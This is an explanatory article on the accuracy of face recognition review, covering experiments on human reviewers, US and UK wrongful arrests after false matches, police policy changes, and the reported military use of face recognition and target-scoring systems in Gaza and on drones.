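Ignoring a wrong label is difficult even for people who try. Fysh and Bindemann, in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), found that people were generally less accurate with a wrong label than with one that said "unresolved". Their volunteers followed the labels even after being told to disregard them, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, which also found that people rely on the labels more when hurried. Covering the face has the same effect, according to Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*.

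An agency can avoid much of this by asking the examiner for a judgement before revealing the software's decision. Howard and colleagues suggest that a third party could then combine the two. That is practical in a criminal investigation, but not for an officer with a few seconds to decide about a traveller.

### Small faces and changed expressions

Most security camera images are much worse than passport photographs. Merino and colleagues showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of mugshots, chosen because they were difficult for software. One picture in each pair was sharp, and the researchers shrank the other until its eyes were 5 to 30 pixels apart. They also ran an ArcFace matcher on the same pairs.

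| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's average certainty | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

An answer of "unsure" apparently counted as incorrect, so the scores below 50% don't mean that people did worse than a coin toss. The more worrying result is that between 30 pixels and 10, accuracy dropped by more than 15 percentage points but certainty by only about two. People also answered faster at 5 pixels than at 30, though they might have been expected to look more carefully at the less detailed images.

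On faces down to 10 pixels in size, the software was far more accurate than the people who would check its matches. A reviewer who overrules a match on a face this small is therefore quite likely to reject a correct one. Training helps only to a limited extent when images are bad. In an earlier experiment that Merino and colleagues summarise, forensic experts were 94% to 99% accurate on the best surveillance pictures and 45% to 54% accurate on the worst.

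Expression can help or hinder a reviewer, depending on whether it is the same in both photographs. Mileva and Burton (2018), in *Smiles in face matching*, showed students pairs of photographs of foreign athletes. The students were right about 76% of pairs with neutral faces, 79% with closed-mouth smiles and 86% with open-mouth smiles. Open-mouth smiles made it easier to match photographs of the same person and to tell two people apart, probably because they reveal the teeth and the creases around the mouth and eyes.

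This benefit applies when both faces are smiling, which is rarely the case when a reviewer compares a camera still with a mugshot. Chen, Lander and Liu (2011) tested changes of expression in *Matching faces with emotional expressions*. Students saw an emotional face for three seconds and then decided whether a neutral face belonged to the same person. Accuracy was lower than in trials where the expression stayed the same, by between 8 points for sad faces and 13.5 for disgusted ones.

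Part of that loss may come from the design of the test, because in the trials without a change the two pictures of a person were identical except for size, which made them easy to match. But the researchers also ran a version in which the second face was turned 60 degrees to the side, so the two pictures always differed. A change of expression still lowered scores by between 6.3 points for surprise and 18.5 for disgust. Disgust was also the hardest expression for the neural networks that Peña and colleagues tested.

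People and software differ more when they compare photos of different people. An unusual expression hardly changes the scores a matcher gives such pairs, at least when the other face is neutral, but it can lead people to mistake two strangers for the same person. Redfern and Benton asked students to sort 40 film stills by identity. The stills showed two Italian actors the students didn't know. Of the 42 students given expressive faces, 38 put both actors in the same pile at least once, compared with 21 of the 43 given neutral faces from the same scenes. This suggests that a reviewer may attribute a real difference between two faces to expression, although sorting 40 stills is a different task from judging one match.

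### Examiners and super-recognisers

Some people are much better at comparing faces than ordinary staff. Forensic facial examiners learn to compare faces feature by feature, and super-recognisers have an exceptional natural ability. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared them on a professional test of 20 difficult pairs. The score is the chance that a participant rates a same-person pair higher than a different-person pair, so guessing would score 50%.

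| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| 19 forensic laboratories, deciding as teams | 97.4% |
| 16 forensic examiners | 91.0% |
| 37 super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| 10 openly available neural networks | 87.6% |
| 106 police officers and students without expertise | 76.2% |

The difference in accuracy between the examiners and the super-recognisers is too small to be meaningful, but they work at different speeds. The examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, and the super-recognisers 1.1 hours. In another test, super-recognisers did very well after seeing the faces for two seconds, whereas examiners were no better than students until they had 30 seconds. An examiner's skill may therefore be of little use at a busy passport gate.

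Many of the super-recognisers' errors were confident judgements that two different people were the same person, a mistake the examiners never made. The examiners also called nearly 10% of pairs inconclusive, which the super-recognisers almost never did. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, likewise found that super-recognisers' judgements clustered at the confident end of the scale. Super-recognisers are therefore better suited to finding leads than to making the last check before an arrest.

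The laboratories' result shows what review can achieve under conditions that few police searches offer. Teams of two to seven people had up to two months, used their own tools and procedures, and worked on images that represented high-quality casework. Towler and colleagues also found that people and neural networks disagree about which faces look alike, so combining their separate judgements can remove errors that either would make alone.

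### How many wrong matches survive a review

The watch list camera raised ten false alerts for every 4.25 correct ones. If staff accepted 21% of the false alerts and 67% of the correct ones, as Edakoth's volunteers did at the strictest level, about two false alerts and three correct ones would remain. The share of wrong alerts would fall from 70% to 42%, but staff would have dismissed a third of the wanted people the software had found. Officers in the street can do better, because they can look at the person from several angles and ask for a name.

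A second reviewer helps less than we might expect, because a close lookalike tends to fool both reviewers. If their mistakes were unrelated, only about 4% of the false matches (21% of 21%) would get past both. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which pairs making joint decisions did no better than the more able partner, or fell short of what unrelated errors would predict.

White and colleagues suggest slipping known matches into the lists that staff review at work, to show how often they miss one. Adding known lookalikes could also show how often they accept the wrong person. Without such checks, an agency knows only how many proposed matches its reviewers rejected, not how many they wrongly approved.

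Better reviewers still can't clear every innocent person, because two people, such as identical twins, may look too alike for any comparison of photographs to tell them apart. Police then need other evidence, such as an alibi. Merino and colleagues note that in the known cases of wrongful arrest, police frequently failed to look for such evidence.

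## Wrongful arrests that began with a face match

Court papers and police statements show how several face matches led to wrongful arrests. Many of the details are claims made by the arrested people in lawsuits that are still undecided.

### Robert Williams, Detroit

In 2018, a security camera filmed a suspected shoplifter at a Shinola watch store in Detroit. Face recognition software flagged Robert Williams's driver's licence photo as a likely match, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Police put Williams's photo in a lineup, and a witness picked it. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

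The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that represented Williams, says he alleged in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the detective misled the judge by leaving facts out of the warrant application. Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time. The police said in a statement quoted in WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement* that officers had been following general policies on technology, identification and arrests. The city settled in June 2024, paying $300,000 and accepting new rules without admitting liability.

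The settlement agreement doesn't describe the store's picture or give a match score, so it doesn't show whether lighting, angle or expression contributed to the false match. The gallery mattered, because the software could flag Williams only if his licence photo was in it. The lawsuit focused on what police did after the match.

### Robert Dillon, Florida

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning, an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The man's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. These details come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon. The ACLU believes the lead investigator sent these phone pictures to neighbouring agencies, although he had the video.

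On 15 December, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that a search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The search used FACES, a system that uses Idemia algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. In 2022, the FACES gallery held over 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driver's licence photos.

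A 93% score doesn't mean a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. The ACLU believes the sergeant never told the investigator how many candidates the search returned or how they scored. If the next two scored 92% and 91%, Dillon's score barely set him apart.

The investigator phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose, but the investigator said he was convinced it was Dillon. When Dillon called the Jacksonville Beach police to check, the person who answered said the investigator's call sounded like a scam.

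In January, the restaurant manager picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was completely sure. She had been busy that night and hadn't heard everything the man said to the girl, but she knew the man as a regular customer, which should have counted against a suspect who lived 300 miles away. Licence plate readers also recorded neither of Dillon's two vehicles in the county over three days. This was weak evidence, since he could have travelled in another car, but it was consistent with his denial.

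According to the complaint, the investigator left the manager's remark about a regular customer, the plate search, the phone call and the poor quality of the pictures out of the warrant application. The ACLU believes police never asked McDonald's for its mobile ordering records, although the man seems to have ordered online or through an app.

A judge signed the warrant in August 2024, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. He spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest (the complaint's figure of 69 is a miscount). Biometric Update reports that Dillon had sent prosecutors text messages indicating that he was working a regular day when the crime occurred.

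Police deny that they relied on face recognition alone. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that two witnesses picked Dillon, though the complaint describes only one, the manager. But the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, later said it was wrong to find probable cause solely from a face recognition result.

The poor image may well have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did. Repeating the search with a clean copy of the video would help to test this. But if the culprit wasn't in the gallery, even a search with a perfect image could only have returned other people. The complaint lists expression among the factors that can make a search less reliable, but does not claim that the man's expression affected this one.

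### Alvi Choudhury, England

Thames Valley Police wanted to identify a burglar filmed by a security camera in Milton Keynes. A search of the Police National Database returned a photograph of Alvi Choudhury, who lived over 100 miles away in Southampton. Hampshire police arrested him at Thames Valley's request. He spent almost ten hours in custody before officers came to interview him and quickly agreed that he clearly wasn't the man in the picture. His solicitor, Iain Gould, gives this account in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. Choudhury is pursuing a civil claim.

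Choudhury had no convictions. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before.

Gould argues that the software's errors with Asian men and younger people made a false match more likely. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the database software found higher false positive rates for both groups. This makes the software a plausible contributor, but error rates for a group can't explain a particular match. Gould doesn't give a score or threshold, or describe the quality of the security camera image.

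He also criticises the police for not accounting for the age of the database photograph, which was taken more than four years before the crime. Ageing mainly lowers the similarity score between two pictures of the same person, so it wouldn't explain why the software picked a stranger. But a reviewer could have attributed real differences between the two men to ageing.

### Angela Lipps, Tennessee and North Dakota

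In spring 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, investigating a similar case, ran a face search with their own software. It returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

Police searched with the photograph on a fake card, not with surveillance footage as early reports had said. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures. He said the photo on a fake card needn't show the person using it. According to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, he also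 said the detectives had assumed the card was the same one used in a Fargo incident on 9 May.

The software may therefore not have made a mistake. If the card carried a picture of Lipps copied from the internet, the match was correct but didn't show who had used the card. If the card showed another woman, the match was false. The public accounts don't establish whose picture it was, and they don't link the result to lighting, expression or image quality.

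Underhill (2026) reports in *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months* that Fargo detectives concluded Lipps's face, build and hair resembled those of the woman in the footage. Lipps says in her lawsuit that the two women differ in build, facial features and tattoos. Prosecutors requested a warrant and a judge approved it. US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting.

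She waited 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), the complaint says the delay arose because officials were resolving both Fargo's warrant and alleged violations of her probation for an unrelated offence. FindLaw, a legal information site, attributes the wait to her attempt to contest extradition.

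Fargo police first interviewed her in December. Zibolski said the jail had no easy way to tell the police she had arrived, and that they could otherwise have resolved the matter sooner. Prosecutors dropped the case after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The jail released her on Christmas Eve, by which time she had lost her home and her car.

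Zibolski told KFGO that he had found oversights and a possible lack of knowledge, but no malice (*Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation*, 2026). In September 2026 Lipps sued for $10 million. Fargo's lawyers deny her allegations and have asked the court to dismiss the case (*Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit*, Electric 94.9, 2026).

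### Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma and Maryland

In Kimberlee Williams's case, police didn't run the search themselves. According to Yu and Wessler, two ACLU staff members, a bank's investigator emailed Crimedex, a mailing list of police and private investigators, a picture of a woman making fraudulent withdrawals. Someone on the list ran the picture through face recognition software and sent back the name of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

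The investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" Williams as a suspect in the first county's case. The match led to investigations in all three counties. Detectives compared the pictures and thought the women looked alike. They didn't check where Williams had been, although social media posts placed her in Oklahoma.

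She spent six months in jail in 2021. Nobody can tell whether the image, the software or the gallery was at fault without knowing who ran the search and what software they used.

### Why a lineup adds so little

The face match had determined which face the manager saw, so the manager's identification was not independent of it, though Dillon's investigator would probably have said that he had two pieces of evidence.

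Face recognition selects people because they look like the culprit. Police then add other photographs to the lineup, called fillers, which resemble the suspect but usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does. A witness who remembers the culprit fairly well is therefore likely to pick the suspect, even if the suspect is innocent. When police find a suspect without face recognition, an innocent suspect may look no more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup.

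In an invented example, 80 of 100 witnesses would pick the suspect from a lineup of six faces if he were guilty. If he is innocent, all six faces resemble the culprit equally, and every witness picks someone, about 17 of 100 will pick him. Witnesses are then nearly five times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. But if the innocent suspect is a close lookalike chosen by software, and 70 of 100 witnesses pick him, they are only about 1.1 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect, and their choice is almost worthless as evidence.

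Yu and Wessler report that lineups of this kind contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests. In other cases, the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison. Officers who know the software's result tend to be influenced by it, as the volunteers were in Howard's experiments with labelled pairs.

The most useful evidence that police had the wrong person often came from sources other than the face. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case in New Jersey, police didn't wait for fingerprint and DNA results that would have pointed to someone else.

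### How many people it has happened to

Several different US totals circulated in 2026:

| Source | Date | Wrongful arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | March | at least 9 |
| Yu and Wessler | April | 14 |
| CBS News | June | more than 12 |
| ACLU complaint for Dillon | July | 15 |

Yu and Wessler name all 14 people. The ACLU later learned of a fifteenth, Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office held for nearly three months. Biometric Update calls Dillon the fifteenth case, but he was already among the 14. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* uses the phrase "more than a dozen", which fits either total.

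The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives the lowest figure, probably because it uses an older list or a stricter definition. Thirteen of the ACLU's cases were already public by the end of March.

The ACLU's list of 15 wrongful arrests doesn't include Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested in Kentucky in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. His case, described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), brings the total to at least 16. The list also covers only arrests involving the police, so it would leave out mistakes by immigration officers who scan faces with a phone app.

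We can't use these totals to calculate how often an arrest based on a face match is wrong, because no national count of such arrests is available. Sixteen mistakes would be 1.6% of 1,000 arrests but 0.016% of 100,000.

The count of mistakes is also incomplete. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years to become public, and Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three. According to Yu and Wessler, the Maryland police hid their use of face recognition from the court in Williams's case. Other people may never learn that software led police to them, or may be unable to prove a mistake. Willie Allen Lynch, who isn't on the list of 14, was arrested in Jacksonville in 2015 over a $50 drug sale. He has always said that FACES misidentified him, but he couldn't get the information he needed to challenge the result.

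Some cases on the list, such as Lipps's, do not show that the software made an error. Most of the known victims are Black, which fits the higher false match rates for Black people found in some tests, but the share also depends on whom police search for and whose pictures are in the gallery.

### What police gain from the tool

Police have good reasons to want a tool that can suggest a name from a picture alone. Dillon's investigator had already searched booking photographs and the local sex offender register without finding a suspect, and no detective could look through 38 million images by eye.

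The searches also produce correct leads. In 2023, a Florida deputy investigating a bar fight used face recognition to identify Robert Dillon as a suspect. Biometric Update reports that he was correctly identified that time. The Metropolitan Police's live cameras in London have also raised few false alerts, although they compare faces with a small watch list rather than millions of photographs.

A wrong lead does little harm if police check it properly. West Fargo's police, whose software produced Lipps's name, decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Lipps was harmed because Fargo's police treated the same lead as an identification.

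Williams would still have preferred Detroit to stop using face recognition. "They thought this was some type of magic they were using," he said in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). A count of the crimes that face recognition helped solve and of the innocent people it led police to investigate would make it easier to decide between a ban and tighter rules. Detroit's police must now report each year how many investigations the technology assisted, and any related lawsuits and settlements.

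### What changed in Detroit

Many police departments already tell officers that a match is only a lead. Jacksonville Beach had such a rule when the investigator in Dillon's case sought a warrant. But the rule didn't specify what other evidence he needed, so he could treat the lineup as confirmation of the match.

After Williams's arrest, Detroit barred arrests based on a match alone, but Metro Times reports that wrongful arrests continued under the newer policies. In February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match and a photo lineup.

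The settlement, attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), sets rules for photo lineups. Before showing a witness a suspect's photograph, police must have reliable evidence against the suspect that doesn't come from face recognition. The lineup can't include the image that the search returned. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect. Even if the witness picks the suspect, police need further independent evidence before they can arrest the suspect or request a warrant.

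Detroit police may use face recognition only on still images and only when investigating homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve any lead. Their report must include the original picture, any edits to it, any faults, such as poor light or a turned head, and the number of other photographs of the suspect in the gallery. That number is useful because a suspect who resembles the culprit in only one of several photographs is a weaker lead. The report goes with any warrant request, so the judge can see how police found the suspect.

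Shoplifting isn't on the list of permitted crimes, so under these rules Detroit police couldn't have run the search that led to Williams. Luring a child isn't on the list either, so the rules would have protected Dillon, but police would also have lost a lead in a serious case.

The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023. If auditors found an arrest or warrant without independent evidence, police had to notify the prosecutor. Detroit can't weaken the rules before June 2028, and the court can enforce the agreement until then.

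Detroit police have run 91% fewer face recognition searches since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary on the OECD's page *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes*. The drop is measured from before the settlement, so the new rules may not explain all of it.

### Courts and other rules

In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective who had identified him. Prosecutors had dropped the charges against Osorio after he showed that he wasn't at the bank. Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. The detective denies wrongdoing.

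The ruling only lets the case continue and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It also leaves room for argument about what counts as corroboration. In a case like Dillon's, police could say the witness corroborated the match, while the ACLU would reply that the witness merely repeated it.

Indiana law prohibits arrests based only on a face match followed by a lineup, as Detroit does. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of face matches in arrest warrants. At least 20 US jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have banned police use of face recognition, according to the ACLU. Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict it. In England and Wales, the College of Policing tells officers to treat matches only as investigative leads, but this guidance didn't prevent Choudhury's arrest.

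Fargo's temporary directive of March 2026 mainly controls who may run a search. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists its five requirements. Only criminal investigators may use face recognition, and a commander must approve each case and keep a record of every search. Detectives must send pictures to a state or federal body and may no longer use another department's software. This would have kept West Fargo's result out of the Lipps investigation. But none of the requirements makes detectives find other evidence before seeking a warrant, so a false match from the state's system could still lead to a wrongful arrest.

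## Face recognition in military targeting

Angela Lipps spent about five months in jail because of a bad identification before her bank records got her out. In a war, soldiers may kill a falsely matched person before anyone finds evidence of the mistake.

Armed forces have used face recognition at checkpoints and may have used it to find people on lists of proposed targets. The US Air Force has paid a company to fit it to drones. There is good public evidence of its use at checkpoints but little of its use with target lists. The evidence for drones consists mainly of one contract and some allegations.

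In *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, Andersin (2025) traces the military use of biometrics to the US invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to a US government audit she cites, American forces used biometrics to capture or kill 1,700 people and to keep 92,000 out of military facilities between 2008 and 2017. Biometrics also include fingerprints and iris scans, and Andersin does not say how many identifications relied on faces or how many were wrong. In Ukraine, the military has used face recognition to identify dead soldiers from both sides.

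### Checkpoints in Gaza

Much of what the public knows about Israel's face recognition programme in Gaza comes from a New York Times report of March 2024, which The Jerusalem Post summarises. The Times's sources were anonymous Israeli officials who considered the programme a misuse of time and resources.

According to these officials, intelligence units of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) first used the software to look for the hostages Hamas had taken on 7 October 2023. After the ground offensive began, they increasingly used it to look for anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups. Soldiers carried cameras running the software into Gaza, and other cameras scanned faces at checkpoints on roads people used to flee the fighting.

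Other organisations support the account of the checkpoints. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, also by Andersin, cites a November 2023 UN report that soldiers were ordering displaced people to show identity documents and undergo what looked like a face scan. The research group Forensic Architecture later identified permanent and temporary checkpoints with remotely controlled cameras.

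The IDF reportedly used two products. One was Google Photos, where it uploaded pictures of known people and used the search function to find them in other pictures. One official said Google Photos worked better than any alternative. In The Intercept's *Google Won't Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* (2024), a Google spokesperson said the product groups similar faces and doesn't identify unknown people. That is consistent with the officials' account, since the military could supply the names itself.

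The other product came from Corsight, an Israeli company, and picked faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage. Corsight advertises accurate recognition with less than half of a face visible, and its president has written that the software works from "extreme angles, even from drones, darkness, poor quality". The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight software on sunny British streets with volunteers who weren't hiding, so its results don't cover those conditions.

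An Israeli official said face recognition had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. The published accounts don't include the number of people scanned, flagged or wrongly flagged, so nobody outside the military can calculate an error rate.

The best-known case is Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet whom soldiers arrested after the software identified him. He says they beat and interrogated him over two days, then released him and told him it had been a "mistake". He also says they knew his full legal name before he spoke. If the software supplied the name, it had matched his face correctly, and the mistake was in what the IDF believed about him. The IDF said it had questioned him because of intelligence about contacts between several civilians and "terror organizations". His case is therefore weak evidence of a false match, but it shows that a correct match can also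 lead to a wrongful arrest.

The IDF declined to discuss the programme. It said it tries to minimise harm to people who aren't involved in the fighting.

### Lavender and lists of proposed targets

Accounts differ on whether Lavender is an ordinary intelligence database or a program that proposes people to kill. According to Fortune (2024), the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported on 3 April 2024 that Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it proposed at least 37,000 targets in the first six weeks of the war. Intelligence analysts reviewed the names and passed some to commanders.

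Human Rights Watch (2024) describes how such a program probably works. Developers start with data on people the military already suspects of being militants, and the program finds characteristics they share. It then scores everyone else in the population on those characteristics. Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a proposed target, much as the owner of a face recognition system chooses a threshold. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, suggests characteristics such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses, which civilians in a war zone often have to do.

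The IDF (2024) says these reports are false. In a statement it last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says being in the database isn't enough to make someone a target. An analyst must identify each target, an intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

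Human Rights Watch cites a 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. That description is hard to reconcile with a database that only organises what analysts already know, but it doesn't show how much commanders relied on the scores.

The military could link face recognition to such a list in two ways. A match at a checkpoint could raise a person's score, for example if their face matched that of someone seen beside a known militant. The military could also use a match shortly before a strike to confirm that someone already on the list is in a particular place.

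Andersin says the data that go into Lavender are unknown, but she infers that it may use face recognition. She bases this on a Unit 8200 commander's statement in 2023 that the unit could locate "dangerous" people from a list in its system.

A Washington Post investigation, as summarised by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT World (2024), reported that the IDF obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes by undisclosed methods. To confirm their identities, it reportedly used custom-built face recognition tools to compare the photographs with data on suspected Hamas members in the Lavender database. If this is true, a false match could have contributed directly to a decision to bomb a house. The IDF's statement about Lavender doesn't mention face recognition, and no public record shows that a face match led to a particular strike.

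Image recognition can also affect a strike without identifying anyone. The Jerusalem Post, in another account of the Washington Post's investigation, describes software that analyses drone footage and smartphone data to estimate how many civilians a bombing might harm. For this estimate, the software only has to detect people in the footage.

Reports often give Lavender an accuracy of 90%. According to Ynetnews, this figure came from an intelligence unit that checked a random sample of the system's results. It measures how often Lavender was right that someone belonged to an armed group, not how well any software matched faces. If a tenth of the 37,000 proposed targets were mistakes, that would be 3,700 people.

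The real number could be higher or lower, partly because it depends on who counts as a member. Sources said the military at times loosened its definition of a Hamas operative, and that police and civil defence workers then ended up on the list. A checker using the looser definition would count those people as correct results.

One source described spending 20 seconds on each proposed target and reviewing dozens a day. For junior militants, reviewers reportedly sometimes checked only that the target was a man. Even trained facial examiners need longer than 20 seconds to compare two faces well, so a review this short would also be a poor safeguard against false matches.

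### Drones that look for a particular person

RealNetworks makes face recognition software called SAFR. Biometric Update's *US military says it can put facial recognition into robot drones*, which relies on a New Scientist report, says the company won an $800,000 contract to integrate SAFR with Air Force drones. One aim was to "open the opportunity for real-time autonomous response by the robot". Newsweek's *DoD AI Drones That Can Recognize Faces Pose Ethical Minefield* adds that special operations forces would use the drones abroad and that they would also gather intelligence.

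An "autonomous response" could mean firing a weapon, following someone or flying lower for a better picture. Neither article reports an armed version, a test result or a mission, and $800,000 is a small sum for a weapons programme. The contract is evidence that the Air Force wanted drones that could recognise faces in flight, but not that it has used one to kill anybody.

Biometric Update also mentions a 2021 UN report about drones armed for Libya's civil war, which allegedly carried face recognition software. Even if they did, this isn't evidence that a drone recognised and attacked a particular person.

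Drones that select targets without face recognition are already in use. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a New York Times report about an attack on Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July, in which an experimental AI-guided drone headed for propane tanks at a petrol station, hit a wall before reaching them and exploded, killing three civilians.

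That drone's target was any propane tank, which is easier to recognise than a particular person. A tank looks much the same from one day to the next, while a drone looking for one man has to tell him apart from everyone who resembles him. The attack still shows that an armed force was willing to use a drone that could guide itself to a target. It also shows that a failure in flight could kill bystanders, whatever the software had recognised.

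### A frightened face from above

Suppose a drone has a wanted man's identity photograph in its memory and films a street at dusk as people run from an explosion. Some have pulled scarves over their mouths to keep out the dust.

Movement alone may make the image unusable. A person running at five metres a second covers five centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which is almost the distance between his eyes. If his eyes are 24 pixels apart in the image, each point on his face smears across about 20 pixels. A shorter exposure would reduce the smear but let in less light, making the image noisier.

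A fearful expression alone probably causes fewer errors, since the strongest network in Peña and colleagues' tests performed well on fearful faces in sharp, frontal photographs. In the street, the open mouth and wide eyes are combined with blur, a scarf and a steep camera angle, and these problems can cause many more mistakes together than separately.

No published test combines all these conditions. The nearest evidence is the BRIAR footage, filmed from drones and distant cameras, of people who were not fleeing or fighting. FarSight's face matcher missed more than half the people it should have found in that footage.

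With a strict threshold, most of these problems would make the system miss the man it was looking for. He would escape, and people could also die if he was about to attack. But a miss would spare anyone the software might otherwise have mistaken for him. As with police searches, the danger to bystanders grows if the operator lowers the threshold, uses none, or compares two badly exposed pictures.

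The task matters as much as the threshold. The expected number of false matches is roughly the number of faces, multiplied by the number of people on the list and by the false match rate (FMR). These are the results for an assumed FMR of one in 100,000, which may be far too low for pictures like these:

| Task | Faces seen | People on the list | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that one man is at a house | 10 | 1 | 0.0001 |
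| Look for one man in a market | 500 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Look for anyone on a list in a market | 500 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Scan a displaced population | 200,000 | 100 | 200 |

The last row has the same result as an example in Andersin's article, in which 0.1% of 200,000 people wrongly match someone on a list. The article gives the total as 2,000, but it should be 200.

The calculation that makes the house look like the safest case assumes that no one else there is related to the target. But a man's brothers, sons and cousins are more likely to be at his house than almost anywhere else, and software can confuse close relatives far more often than strangers. This matters because the IDF reportedly had a tool called "Where's Daddy?" that alerted operators when a marked person had entered a particular place, often his family home.

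Filming a person for longer can make identification more or less reliable, depending on how the system uses the frames. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second contains 18,000 frames, and a system that combines them may get a much better template than it would from one picture. But if one frame scoring above the threshold is enough for a match, a bystander who stays in view has many more chances to be wrongly matched.

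Unlike a police officer in the street, a drone operator can't ask a person's name or look at them up close, and often has only the picture the software used. People are poor at comparing faces that appear small in an image, so an operator's approval is a much better safeguard if it draws on other evidence, such as a recent sighting by someone who knows the target.

### What the law requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States haven't ratified it, but Andersin describes its rules on distinction and precautions as customary law, which also binds states that haven't ratified the treaty.

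The principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military targets. They may attack enemy soldiers, and the IDF's procedures also allow attacks on members of organised armed groups. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Soldiers in an ordinary battle don't need to know an enemy's name, because his uniform shows that they may attack him. A name matters when the enemy wears civilian clothes and the attacker relies on intelligence about a particular person. Face recognition can help to establish who that person is, but it can't show whether the intelligence about him is true or whether he has since left the armed group. If he is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, attacking him is unlawful even if the match is correct.

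Errors in the list therefore limit what better face recognition can achieve. Suppose that nine out of ten people on a list are fighters, and that the software identifies the right person in 99 of 100 strikes and mistakes a civilian for the target in the other. About 89 of the 100 strikes would hit a fighter. Perfect software would raise that to only 90, because the other ten strikes would still hit people who were wrongly listed.

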